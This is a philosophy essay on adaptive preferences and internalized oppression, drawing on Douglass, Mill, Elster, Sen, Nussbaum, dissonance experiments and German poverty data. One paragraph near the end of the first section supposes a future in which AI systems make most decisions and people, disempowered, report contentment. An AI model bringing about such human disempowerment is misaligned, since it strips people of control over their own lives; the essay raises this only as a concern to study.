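# Adaptive Preferences and Internalized Oppression: Do the Dominated Come to Accept Their Place, and Could People Under AI?

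## Why the dominated may seem content: terms and competing explanations

Philosophers, economists and psychologists use the concepts of adaptive preferences and internalized oppression to explain why people with little power often say they are content. Roughly, an adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk to fit what is available, and internalized oppression is a low opinion of one's own group, learned from the people above it. Writers have applied both ideas mainly to slavery, caste and the subordination of women. Both compete with plainer explanations, such as fear of speaking honestly. The dispute matters in practice because defenders of unequal arrangements have often cited the satisfaction of the people at the bottom as evidence that nothing is wrong.

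Three examples illustrate how dominated people may seem content. An enslaved man in Maryland in the 1820s tells a stranger who asks about his master that the master is kind. Douglass, in Chapter III of the autobiography he published in 1845 after escaping slavery, wrote that enslaved people "almost universally" gave that answer. A labourer from one of the lowest castes in an Indian village tells a visiting researcher that carting away dead cattle is his proper duty. A poor widow in Calcutta tells a health surveyor that she is well, though she is ill and underfed.

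The labourer is an invented example, but the widow comes from a 1940s survey that the economist Amartya Sen made well known. *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (Karavolas, 2017), an honours thesis in philosophy, recounts the survey's finding that far fewer widows than widowers called their health poor, although widows were among the worst-off people in that society.

### Five explanations

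The speaker's desires may have adapted. In that case, the enslaved man has stopped wanting the freedom he cannot get, and he calls his master kind because other masters are worse. The labourer no longer thinks about other work. The widow has felt weak for so long that she thinks weakness is normal.

Or she may believe she deserves no better. On this account, the enslaved man thinks people like him need a master, the labourer thinks his birth suited him to handling carcasses, and the widow thinks a woman without a husband has no right to complain about her health.

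A third possibility is bargained compliance, going along with a harmful arrangement because, given the alternatives, complying serves the person better than refusing. The enslaved man stays near his wife and children. The labourer who clears away the farmers' cattle gets grain from them. The widow keeps her corner of her in-laws' house by causing them no trouble. None of these people has to be mistaken to comply, and theories disagree on this point. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories on which accepting abuse is irrational or shows a lack of autonomy with theories on which it can be a sound response to the alternatives a woman has.

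She may also be feigning contentment, which means acting satisfied because honesty would bring punishment. The stranger on the road may know the master, the landlord's son may be standing next to the researcher, and the widow's in-laws may be listening from the next room.

Finally, she may value this life for reasons she would keep if she were free. The labourer may believe on religious grounds that what matters is doing one's own duty well, whatever it is. The widow may admire endurance and find it undignified to talk about ailments. This explanation fits the enslaved man least well. He may care about his craft, his faith or even his master as a person, but it is hard to find a reason for valuing enslavement itself that he would still hold once freed.

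Real cases often fall between two of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on male relatives, but they also value the modesty that the veil signifies and the higher standing it gives them over other Muslim women. Modesty seems like something they might value under any arrangement, while the standing looks more like a reward for complying, since it has value only where people rank women by how strictly they keep to seclusion.

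### What would tell the explanations apart

Under all five explanations, a dominated person would say the same thing to a stranger. The explanations predict different responses when she is alone with her own group, or when whatever closes off her alternatives (a law, a husband's power, poverty) goes away. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "hidden transcript" for what subordinates say and do out of sight of those who dominate them, and "public transcript" for what they say in front of them.

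| Explanation | Alone with her own group | When the constraint lifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her desires have adapted | She still says she is content, and seldom mentions what she cannot have | She comes to want the new options, perhaps only after some time |
| She believes she deserves no better | She defends the ranking, and applies it to the others in the room | She holds back from options she thinks too good for her |
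| She has struck the best bargain available | She grumbles about the terms and explains why she keeps to them | She leaves once leaving pays better |
| She is pretending | She drops the show and says what she thinks | She speaks openly, and leaves if she can |
| She values this life for its own sake | She gives the same reasons she gave the stranger | She keeps the life |

Private talk is a good way to detect pretence, but it is a poor test for most of the other explanations. A woman will tell her friends that she is content whether her desires have adapted, she thinks herself inferior, or she values her way of life, so the listener has to ask for her reasons. Lifting the constraint separates adapted desires from real attachment, given enough time. It is much less useful for separating attachment from a sense of inferiority, because in both cases the woman keeps living as she did. To tell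 those two apart, it helps to ask whether she thinks a person of higher rank would be right to live as she does. If she thinks the life is good in itself, she should say yes.

Constraints are also rarely removed completely. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that English wives hardly ever used the laws that protected them against violent husbands, and that a wife who did go to court would then try to disclose as little as possible and beg for her husband to escape punishment. Mill's explanation was that the law returned the wife to her husband's physical power, so complaining made further violence more likely. Someone who looked only at the statutes might miss this constraint and conclude that these women had been free to complain and had chosen not to.

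More than one row of the table can apply to the same person. Douglass attributed much of enslaved people's praise for their masters to fear, but he said his own praise had not been a lie, because he was comparing his master with other slaveholders nearby. Fear and a lowered standard can both lead the same person to give the same answer, so showing that one explanation is true of someone does not rule out the others.

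### Adaptive preference and internalized oppression

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options were closed to her, and that she might not have had if they had been open. Suppose a woman has never cared for music and lives where women may not perform it. Her indifference matches her options, but it is not adaptive because the ban did not cause it.

The causal part needs care, because everybody forms preferences within limits. Karavolas gives the example of someone who dislikes spicy food but might not have if they had grown up eating it. To exclude such cases, Karavolas follows the political theorist Jon Elster, who held that the adjustment happens without the person's awareness, as with the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Unlike the fox, the person who dislikes spicy food can say where the dislike came from and can imagine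 having turned out otherwise. Elster's account involves a desire that someone first had and then gave up, but Martha Nussbaum and Sen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, also count preferences that come from lifelong habit, where no earlier desire existed.

Karavolas also objects to the Calcutta widow as an example, because she has misjudged her condition rather than come to prefer illness to health. The objection is right about the widow, and it shows that "adaptation" can mean a change either in what someone wants or in the standard by which she judges what she has. The standard can fall while the want stays the same, so the widow may want to be healthy as much as anyone does and think that she is.

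Internalized oppression is the acceptance by members of a subordinate group of the beliefs that justify their low position, including beliefs about their own inferiority. *Internalized Oppression and Its Varied Moral Harms* (Liebow, 2016) defines it similarly and describes how the philosopher Sandra Bartky thought it develops in women. In her view, women seldom see other women in positions of power and take this, often without noticing, as proof that women cannot hold such positions, so their exclusion seems to confirm the belief that justifies it. Bartky added that women seldom accept this belief completely. A woman may see herself as both inferior and capable, and blame the resulting distress on a flaw in her own character. If Bartky is right, people who have internalized their oppression will contradict themselves, and a single interview may record only one of their conflicting views.

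An adaptive preference concerns what a person wants, while internalized oppression concerns what she believes about people like herself. Either can occur without the other. Take a woman who wanted to study medicine at eighteen, but whose country bars women from universities. At forty she runs a shop, finds the thought of lectures tedious, and would turn down a university place. She also thinks that women are as clever as men and that the law is an insult. Her desire has adapted, but her opinion of herself is intact. Now take a clerk who has internalized the belief that his people lack the judgment for high office. He privately suspects that he would disgrace such a post, but he wants promotion as much as ever and applies for it every year.

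Liebow describes a real case similar to the clerk's. The writer Ross Gay, who is black, recalled being afraid at a shop's alarm gate that he had unknowingly put something in his pockets, and praying during traffic stops that there were no drugs in his car, although he does not use drugs. He had come to suspect himself of the same things that the people around him suspected him of. Nothing in the account suggests that he had stopped wanting them to treat him as innocent.

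Karavolas argues for the same separation with a weaker example. Sarah grows up in a household that prizes domestic life, admires her mother, and prefers raising a family to going to university. Karavolas counts this as internalized oppression without an adaptive preference, because university was open to her. But Karavolas also allows that a restriction on someone's options can be "literal or imaginative", and a girl who has never been able to picture herself as a student faces an imaginative one. Karavolas also doesn't say that Sarah thinks women are inferior, and Sarah may simply like her mother's life.

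The two conditions often occur together. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who tends not to form interests of her own and considers the few she does form less important than her husband's. Having few wants looks like adaptation, and ranking them below his looks like a belief about her worth. The description leaves open which came first. The order would matter to anyone hoping to change her situation, since new opportunities might revive her wants without persuading her that they count as much as his.

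### Where the ideas came from

Étienne de La Boétie, later a French magistrate, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations obey a single tyrant who has no power except what they give him. He wrote the essay around 1552, while still a law student, and it was printed only after his death. His main answer was custom. The first generation submits to force, but their children "obey without regret" because they know no other condition and think their own is natural. He also offered a theory of bargained compliance, in which half a dozen favourites profit from the tyrant, six hundred people profit from the favourites, six thousand profit from the six hundred, and so on until millions have some stake in the regime. And he pitied the courtiers, who have to look cheerful while they are afraid. He had no way to tell how much of a people's obedience each of these explains.

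Mary Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), applied the idea of custom to the education of girls. She argued that a girl who learns from infancy that beauty is her only source of power will spend her life decorating her cage. She tried to test this with a loose comparison to army officers, who, she said, also go into the world with manners and little learning, and also become fond of dress and flirtation. If men with that schooling show the same supposedly feminine weaknesses, schooling explains them better than sex does.

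Opponents of equality said that men's rule over women differed from other forms of domination because women accepted it. Mill replied that many did not. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and nobody could know how many more privately wanted it too. He added that subject classes at first complain only about the abuse of the power over them, never about the power itself, so a wife who objects to her husband's cruelty but says nothing about marriage law has not thereby approved of that law. He described women as living in a "chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined", each watched by the man whose favour she needed.

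Mill's most original claim was that "men do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments." Other masters relied on fear and were satisfied with service, he argued, but men had turned the whole of education to producing women who thought submission was their nature. The training was effective because women were attracted to men, a wife depended on her husband for every pleasure, and she could reach any public ambition only through him. Mill asked his readers to imagine young serfs raised to compete for a lord's personal affection, with every other interest shut off from them. He thought almost everyone would then have taken the difference between serf and lord for a fact of nature.

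Mill's two lines of argument are in some tension, because the more thoroughly education shapes women's minds, the harder it is to explain the petitions. He seems to have thought that the training was powerful but incomplete, and he said that the surprising thing was the number of protests. He had no measurements of how many women the training had persuaded. To anyone who took women's acquiescence as evidence in favour of the system, he replied that no society had tried the alternative, so there was no experience with which to compare the two.

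The same uncertainty would arise if people lost control to AI. Suppose AI systems made most decisions in workplaces, governments and private lives, and people had little effective influence over any of them, a condition known as disempowerment. People who hid their resentment, or who put up with the arrangement as the best option available, would still want control back and might take it if they saw a chance. Others might be satisfied for reasons that would hold up even if they still had a choice, and it is not obvious that anyone should object to that. But people whose wants had shrunk to fit the arrangement, or who had come to believe that humans are unfit to make such decisions, would have no reason to reverse it, and would report in a survey that they were content.

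## How desires shrink to what is available

The best-known account of how desires shrink comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox and the grapes. In Elster's explanation, the fox wants the grapes and discovers that he can't have them. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and a process he is unaware of relieves the tension by lowering the value he puts on the grapes. He never decides to stop wanting them, and he believes he has simply noticed that they are sour.

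Elster was criticizing the version of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't reach them, and Elster argued that it is hard to justify excluding him by appealing to a preference that the exclusion produced.

### A planner who records no loss

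Economists usually describe choice with a preference ordering and a feasible set, the options a person can actually choose. Elster called this the thin theory of rationality. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) describes Elster's usual method as starting from this theory and departing from it in deliberately limited ways. Explaining sour grapes requires only one such departure.

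Let X be the set of all options under discussion and let S be the feasible set, which is a subset of X. A person has an ordering R of everything in X, and she picks her highest-ranked option in S. In the thin theory, R stays the same whatever S is. If a shop runs out of pears, a customer who likes pears best buys apples but still likes pears best. The fox's ordering depends on his feasible set, so we write it as R(S). He ranks the grapes above going without when S contains them and below when it does not. His preference is adaptive if losing the grapes caused the switch.

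Suppose a woman can be a clerk, run a market stall or work in the fields, and her town then bars women from clerking. The numbers represent how much she values each job.

| Job | Value while all three are open | Value some years after the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk | 10 | 3 |
| Market stall | 6 | 6 |
| Field labour | 4 | 4 |

A planner who cares only about satisfied preferences might measure a worker's loss as the value of the job she wants most minus the value of the job she has. Before the ban she is a clerk, and the loss is 10 − 10 = 0. Just after the ban she runs the stall but still wants to be a clerk, so the loss is 10 − 6 = 4. Some years later the stall is the job she wants most, and the loss is 6 − 6 = 0. The planner now measures the same loss as before the ban, although the worker's situation has not improved since it began and she likes the stall no better than she did then.

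The planner can object that she has gone from a job worth 10 to a job worth 6 only by using her old valuation of clerking. She now values clerking at 3, so lifting the ban and making her a clerk would take her from 6 down to 3. Repeal would satisfy her old preferences and keeping the ban would satisfy her new ones, so a rule of only satisfying her preferences gives the planner no way to choose.

The problem gets worse if everybody adapts completely. Then, for any feasible set S, the option that R(S) ranks highest is in S, so the measured loss is always zero and the planner can't rank any set of opportunities above any other. Weaker rules than the planner's also have problems. Elster (1986) lists conditions that a social ranking should meet, including that society should never prefer one option to another if every individual prefers the second. If everyone in the town has come to prefer stalls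 to clerking, that condition forbids the planner from ranking clerking above stalls.

The table also shows what Elster meant by saying that adaptation tends to overshoot. Clerking only had to fall to 6 for the woman to stop feeling frustrated, but it fell to 3, below field labour. If her stall failed after the town lifted the ban, she would go to the fields rather than apply for a clerk's post.

### Other ways that wants come to match options

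In the formula R(S), wants depend on options in an unspecified way, so several different processes fit it. Elster most wanted to set aside character planning, in which someone sees that her options are limited and deliberately changes her wants until she can satisfy them. The Stoics recommended it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives the example of a person who is always very hungry and so trains herself to like cheap food. Elster thought character planning could fit wants exactly to what is possible, whereas sour grapes adjusts them too far. He also thought character planning usually works by making available options seem better, while sour grapes makes unavailable ones seem worse. He regarded character planning as compatible with freedom.

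Preferences can also change through learning. A woman who clerks for two years, finds it dull and moves to a market stall also comes to prefer the stall, but only after trying both. One way to tell learning from adaptation is to offer the option again. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that the aversions Elster had in mind reverse quickly, so someone who has sneered at a promotion for years may admit, when offered it, that she always wanted it. A former clerk who knows the work is dull won't change her mind because a vacancy comes up.

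New information can lower the value of an option too. If women who used to clerk say that the office is freezing and the pay comes late, others can reasonably think less of the job, whether or not they could get it. Breakey argues that the fox is irrational because he believes the grapes are sour without any evidence. Breakey contrasts him with someone who stops wanting a thing because wanting it makes her miserable, but who still believes it is good. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and includes cases that happen largely without reflection, as when a person slowly gets over a former lover. If the barred woman has adapted in this way, she may say that a clerk's post is a good thing to have but that she doesn't want one, and she has made no mistake that anyone could correct.

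Breakey also distinguishes both of these from resignation, in which a person still wants something but has learned that nothing she does makes a difference, or that her wants don't count. Resigned people may look adapted because they have stopped trying, but they are unhappy and would presumably say so if they felt safe to answer honestly.

Finally, other people can alter someone's wants on purpose. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Sour grapes can happen without anyone intending to change what people want. The town council may have barred women from clerking to protect men's wages, without any thought of what women would come to want.

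### Freedom and hidden causes

Elster proposed a condition that would rule out adaptive preferences. If a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped her desire. So if the woman could be a clerk tomorrow and still prefers her stall, that preference is not a case of sour grapes.

Passing Elster's condition counts in favour of a woman's preference, but failing it shows very little, because a woman barred from clerking might have chosen to run a stall anyway. Even passing is not conclusive. The previous section described a woman who wanted to study medicine at eighteen and, after two decades of a ban on women at universities, finds the idea of lectures tedious. Suppose her country now lifts the ban and she still stays away. She passes the condition because she is free to attend, but the ban still explains her choice. The condition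 seems to work best for aversions that disappear as soon as the option returns, and less well for wants that have become fixed over twenty years.

Elster distrusted adaptive preferences because he thought they were not autonomous. Colburn objects that this argument is circular, because Elster never found a definition of autonomy that satisfied him and settled for calling a desire autonomous if it had not come from sour grapes or some similar mechanism. This also leaves Elster without a firm line between sour grapes and character planning. He can't just say that sour grapes is unconscious, because hunger and tiredness also give people wants without any conscious process, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. It doesn't help to say that in character planning a person's higher-order preferences (her preferences about what to prefer) reshape her ordinary ones. Colburn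 cites the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes, but who also wants not to have such disobedient wants. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society with no place for independent women.

Colburn's own proposal is that adaptive preferences are covert. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it can explain the preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because he can't reach them. He then has to find another reason for not wanting them or disown the preference. Hunger isn't covert, since people who know why they are hungry stay hungry. Neither is character planning, because the planner knew what she was doing all along. The influence on the cinema audience is covert, so Colburn's condition identifies a fault that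 sour grapes shares with manipulation.

The proposal explains fairly clearly why the fox's preference is not really his own, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. A woman who says "I stopped thinking about clerking because there was no point" knows exactly what happened to her, so nothing is covert by Colburn's test. Yet the planner's sums are the same for her as for a woman who has convinced herself that clerking ruins the eyes. Covertness therefore bears on whether a person has decided for herself what to value. It doesn't settle how much the exclusion harmed her or whether anyone should discount what she now wants, which a later section discusses.

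### Laboratory evidence

Elster's claim about how minds work needs evidence other than a fable. The nearest experimental work concerns cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of having thoughts or actions that conflict. Festinger proposed that people reduce this discomfort by changing what they think. For example, a person who has just chosen one of two good things has a reason to think less of the one she gave up.

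Jack Brehm tested this in 1956. People who chose between two items they had valued about equally then rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower (summarised in Sharot, 2010). In many later experiments with this design, participants ranked a set of items, chose between two of them, and ranked the whole set again. Psychologists call the widening gap between the chosen and rejected items "spreading", and for decades they treated it as proof that choosing changes preferences.

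Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the design produces spreading even when nobody's preferences change. An example with invented numbers shows how. A hundred people each rank fifteen items and then choose between the items they put 7th and 9th, which are two places apart. A single ranking is a noisy measure of what people like. Suppose that 75 of them like the 7th item rather more than their ranking showed, and that if they ranked everything again they would on average put it three places ahead of the other. The remaining 25 really prefer the 9th item and would on average put it one place ahead. (The average gap over all hundred is still two places.)

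Everyone now chooses the item she really prefers. In the second ranking, the 75 put their chosen item three places ahead of its rival instead of two, a gain of one. The 25 move theirs from two places behind to one place ahead, a gain of three. The average gain is one and a half places, and an experimenter who did not know about the noise would conclude that choosing had changed people's minds, when it had only revealed which people the first ranking had mismeasured.

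Adding a control group that ranks twice without choosing does not solve the problem if researchers drop the participants who choose the item they had ranked lower, as they often did. On average, about a quarter of participants do this. In the example, the 75 who remain show a gain of one place and the control group shows none, although again no one's preferences have changed.

Chen and Risen offered a general proof, which assumes only that rankings measure preferences imperfectly and that preferences at least partly guide both rankings and choices. They also ran experiments in which participants made both rankings before choosing anything. Spreading still appeared, so the choice can't have caused it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mathematical error in the theorem as stated but recovered a version of it. The worry doesn't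 depend on a general theorem, because a single example like the one above shows that spreading can occur without any change of preference.

Researchers have since tried designs that avoid the flaw. In blind-choice experiments, people pick between options they can't identify, so the choice can't reveal what they already liked. Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that spreading still appears. In choice-blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps the options, so that people believe they picked the one they had turned down. Prior liking can't easily explain a later shift towards that option, because it ought to favour the one they actually picked. Johansson (2013) concluded from such an experiment that choices can affect later preferences. The effect is probably real, but Brehm's design was a poor way to demonstrate it or measure its size.

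It also differs somewhat from the effect Elster described. Brehm's participants gave something up by choosing something else. A woman barred from clerking has turned nothing down, so she has no decision to justify to herself.

Experiments on induced compliance are somewhat closer to her position. Participants write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, and then report their attitude to it. They typically shift further towards the essay's position if the experimenter reminds them that they are free to refuse than if the experimenter simply tells them to write. The usual explanation is that people who are told to write can attribute their behaviour to the instruction. If that is right, dissonance is a weak explanation for contentment among the dominated, because an enslaved man can always attribute his work to his master's coercion.

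Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study with only ten people in each group. Some students wrote in favour of the unpopular policy after a reminder that they could decline, some did so because the experimenter told them to start, and some wrote on a neutral topic. Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse (6.5 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale), but it made no difference to their attitudes. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among those reminded of their freedom and by 0.97 among those under instruction, while the neutral group moved by 0.47. In *When replication fails*, a reply to critics of the replication, Sleegers (2024) added that much of the older dissonance literature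 rests on studies too small to be reliable.

This undermines a central claim of dissonance research, but it mildly supports the idea that people adapt under compulsion, since students who felt less free changed their attitudes just as much as the others. The evidence is weak, though. The students who were reminded of their freedom went from about 1.6 to 2.6 on a nine-point scale, so they still firmly opposed the policy. An experimenter's instruction is also a very gentle form of compulsion. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students who spend five minutes thinking up arguments may persuade themselves without any dissonance.

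The replication also bears on the second step of Elster's account, in which discomfort drives the change. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote on a neutral topic. But among the students who wrote for the policy after the reminder, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to it, the opposite of what we would expect if people changed their attitudes to relieve the feeling. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test this, and researchers disagree about what pattern to expect when people report their feelings only after their attitudes may have changed.

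### Do people get used to hardship?

Panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year, provide the best evidence of what years of deprivation do to people. A few minutes in a laboratory can't show this. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used data on almost 54,000 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household's income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. Each year, interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The economists compared each person's answers while poor with their answers at other times, so that differences in temperament between people would not distort the result.

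Poor people were less satisfied. Someone just under the poverty line scored about 0.14 points lower than when she was not poor, and someone at half the line scored about 0.35 points lower, roughly the drop that follows a marital separation. To see whether people adapted, Clark and colleagues looked at 8,115 cases in which a person became poor during the survey. The gap stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 points however long the poverty had lasted, whereas it should have shrunk each year if people were adapting.

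The one exception was women who had been poor for five years or more. They were closer to their old level of satisfaction, and the improvement came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor. The economists suggest that widowhood may be involved, since many people recover from the loss of a partner. This result is based on very few cases, because fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,600 spells of poverty among women lasted that long.

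The economists also tested more mundane explanations for the flat line. Deepening poverty could have hidden adaptation, but accounting for how poor people were made no difference. Those who adapt best might also escape poverty soonest and drop out of the comparison, but the pattern was the same when the economists left out shorter spells. The method can detect recovery, since it found a sharp one among people whose poverty began with the loss of a partner.

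Unemployment seems to be another hardship that people do not get used to. Clark and colleagues report that panel studies have found that people adapt to many life events but not to unemployment, and that among people still out of work, the long-term unemployed are no more satisfied than those who lost their jobs recently. Unemployment does not explain the poverty result, because fewer than one in ten of the people who became poor had just become unemployed. Those who had were more likely than the others to recover some of their satisfaction while still poor, probably because they found work.

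This study has less evidence on disability. About 5 per cent of poverty spells began in the same year as a disability, and these people's satisfaction rose and fell without steadily improving. The group is small, its members became poor as well as disabled, and a third of the people in the panel who become disabled later stop being disabled. The results show no sign of adaptation, but they are too limited to rule out a modest amount.

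These findings count against the claim that deprived people generally become satisfied. A planner who read the German answers would have seen the loss every year, unlike the planner in the earlier example, who recorded none after a few years. Clark and colleagues tested Sen's worry that deprivation might not show up in what people report, and concluded that the supposedly happy slaves in their data "turn out to be not so happy after all."

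Elster could still be right about the fox, because sour grapes concerns a particular thing that someone can't have, while a life-satisfaction score covers everything at once. A man who has been poor for four years may have stopped wanting a car, or come to think that holidays abroad are overrated, and still be unhappy about being poor. The German data make the step from "her wants have shrunk" to "she is content" doubtful. People may also have lowered their standards while their lives got worse in ways that income doesn't capture, such as running out of savings. For these two effects to cancel out, they would have to proceed at about the same rate year after year.

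The more serious limit is that Clark and colleagues tested for adaptation only in spells of poverty that began after people joined the survey, because they could not tell how long earlier spells had lasted. Everyone they tested had therefore spent some time above the poverty line first, and most had seen their income fall sharply when they crossed it. Someone who has been poor since birth has no better-off years to look back on, and may never have learned to want the things she would be dissatisfied without.

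## How women learn to expect less

Sour grapes can't explain why someone never wanted a thing. Suppose the woman barred from clerking has a daughter, born after the ban, who has never met a woman clerk or thought of becoming one. The daughter has no frustration to relieve by telling herself that office work is dull. The planner recorded a loss of 4 for the mother just after the ban, but will record a loss of zero for the daughter in every year of her life.

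*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, distinguishes between adapting one's goals and adapting the means of reaching them. A girl who wants money of her own and assumes that women get it by running a stall has adapted her means. She has lost much more if she has adapted her goals, so that it has never occurred to her that a woman might have money of her own.

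The mother and daughter would probably respond differently if the town lifted the ban. The mother might quickly remember that she once wanted to clerk. The daughter never wanted to, so she would have to learn to want it, perhaps by watching other women do it first. She might already agree that a clerk's wages would be nice, but she lacks an aspiration, a level of life that she regards as a goal for herself and not just as something she would like if anything were possible.

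### Why satisfaction misleads

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argued that happiness and satisfied desires are poor measures of deprived people's well-being. They may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope of improvement, or willing to accept the established order as legitimate. Anyone in that position has good reason to enjoy "small mercies" and to want only what seems feasible, because this spares her constant disappointment. She then reports more satisfaction, though she is still as underfed and overworked as before.

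That list mixes adaptation with resignation, but this matters little for Sen's immediate purpose. If any of these conditions is common, a government that relies on satisfaction surveys will underestimate deprivation.

Sen also used a measure that doesn't adapt to low expectations, the number of women who are alive. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men in the 1980s, while India had 93. The ratio was 103 in the southern state of Kerala but 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab in the north. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures are strong evidence that many women and girls were getting less food and medical care than men and boys, but they don't show that the women thought this was fair.

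Sen discussed an observation, often made by other scholars, that a typical Indian village woman asked about her personal welfare would find the question unintelligible or answer for her whole family. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare didn't apply in such societies. Sen replied that a woman can be ill or malnourished whether or not she has a concept of her own welfare, and that lacking the concept helps keep the inequality going.

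Sen treats a household as a group of people who gain by cooperating but have opposed interests in dividing the gains. Other things equal, a member gets a worse deal if she would be badly off should cooperation fail, if she attaches little value to her own well-being, or if the family thinks she contributes little. A family's view of her contribution depends more on the cash she brings in than on how hard she works. Sen cites studies of how people spend their time in which women did a huge amount of work, although their families regarded their economic contribution as modest. Women who got less schooling and less paid work are also in a weaker position to bargain, and the same pattern tends to repeat for their daughters. In this account, low expectations result from deprivation and also help cause it.

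### Three cases from India

Nussbaum gives examples of such expectations in *Women and Human Development*. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did the housework. Jayamma didn't protest about either arrangement, and according to Nussbaum she didn't feel that anyone was wronging her.

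The third case is a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, they apparently felt no anger about these conditions and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They answered "We are cleaner now" almost in chorus when Nussbaum asked about the biggest change.

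The villagers are the best example of the three, because they had known no other way of living and began to complain after they learned of one. But their earlier silence could have had another cause. People also learn from a government programme that an official is willing to listen, and women who had always disliked the dirty water might have started petitioning for that reason. This explains less well why they began washing more often and keeping flies off their food, which suggests that they had learned something about health.

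Vasanti and Jayamma fit less well. Vasanti never thought abuse was good or even tolerable in itself, and she eventually left. Jayamma knew she couldn't change the wages, so Nussbaum's remark that she didn't waste energy getting upset would also describe resignation. Both seem to have lacked the idea that they were entitled to something else.

### Judging lives by what people can do and be

Sen and Nussbaum proposed the capability approach as a remedy. It assesses a life by what the person can do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in community life and appearing in public without shame. The states and activities a person achieves are her functionings, and her capabilities are the functionings open to her. A wealthy woman who fasts and a poor woman who starves may eat equally little, but only the wealthy woman could eat well.

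Under this approach, an investigator in the Andhra Pradesh village would have recorded the lack of clean water whether or not anyone complained. They would also have recorded a loss for the clerk's daughter in every year of her life, because she can't take the job. Nussbaum goes further than Sen by listing central capabilities that every constitution should guarantee. She chose capability rather than functioning as the political goal so that people remain free not to use what the state secures for them. Critics still call this paternalistic, a charge discussed in a later section.

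Low expectations can still affect the assessment. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter on LibreTexts, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns points out that if a group decides democratically which capabilities matter, people brought up with low ambitions may leave out the ones they think are beyond them. A person may also have a capability and never use it because she believes it isn't for people like her. An assessor who counts only capabilities will mistake this for a free choice.

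Tania Burchardt's analysis of a cohort of British people born in 1970, which LibreTexts summarises, suggests that this second problem is real. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. This doesn't show that those who left expected too little, since a teenager from a poor home may have needed wages and so been less free to stay than she seemed. Robeyns also quotes David Clark, whose 2009 review of the evidence from developing countries found "only limited support" for the claim that poor people adapt in this way.

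### The widows near Calcutta

The example of the Calcutta widow comes from a survey in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. It was probably the survey of a rural area near Calcutta that Lal and Seal (1949) reported in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, quotes the figures from Sen. 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, and none chose "indifferent".

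According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen's point is that very sick people may both say and believe that their health is fine. But the survey recorded only what people said.

If the widows' standards had adapted so that weakness seemed normal to them, that would fit the absence of "indifferent" answers quite well. Being ill has some fairly definite signs, such as fever, but whether a woman calls her health "indifferent" depends almost entirely on how she thinks she ought to feel.

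Ignorance of illness is a slightly different explanation. A woman may have high standards for health but not know that her breathlessness comes from anaemia, particularly if no doctor has ever examined her. She needs a diagnosis, whereas a woman with adapted standards knows how she feels but needs to learn that other people feel better. The women in Andhra Pradesh seem not to have known either that they were ill or that other people felt better.

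The widows may instead have known they were unwell and not said so, out of modesty or fear of their in-laws. A widower who headed his own household risked much less by complaining. No widow called her health "indifferent", which gives some reason to take this explanation seriously, because if standards merely varied from one woman to another, we would expect at least a few to have chosen that answer. The same pattern could also appear if relatives answered for the widows, or if the widows, like the village women Sen describes, took the question to be about their families.

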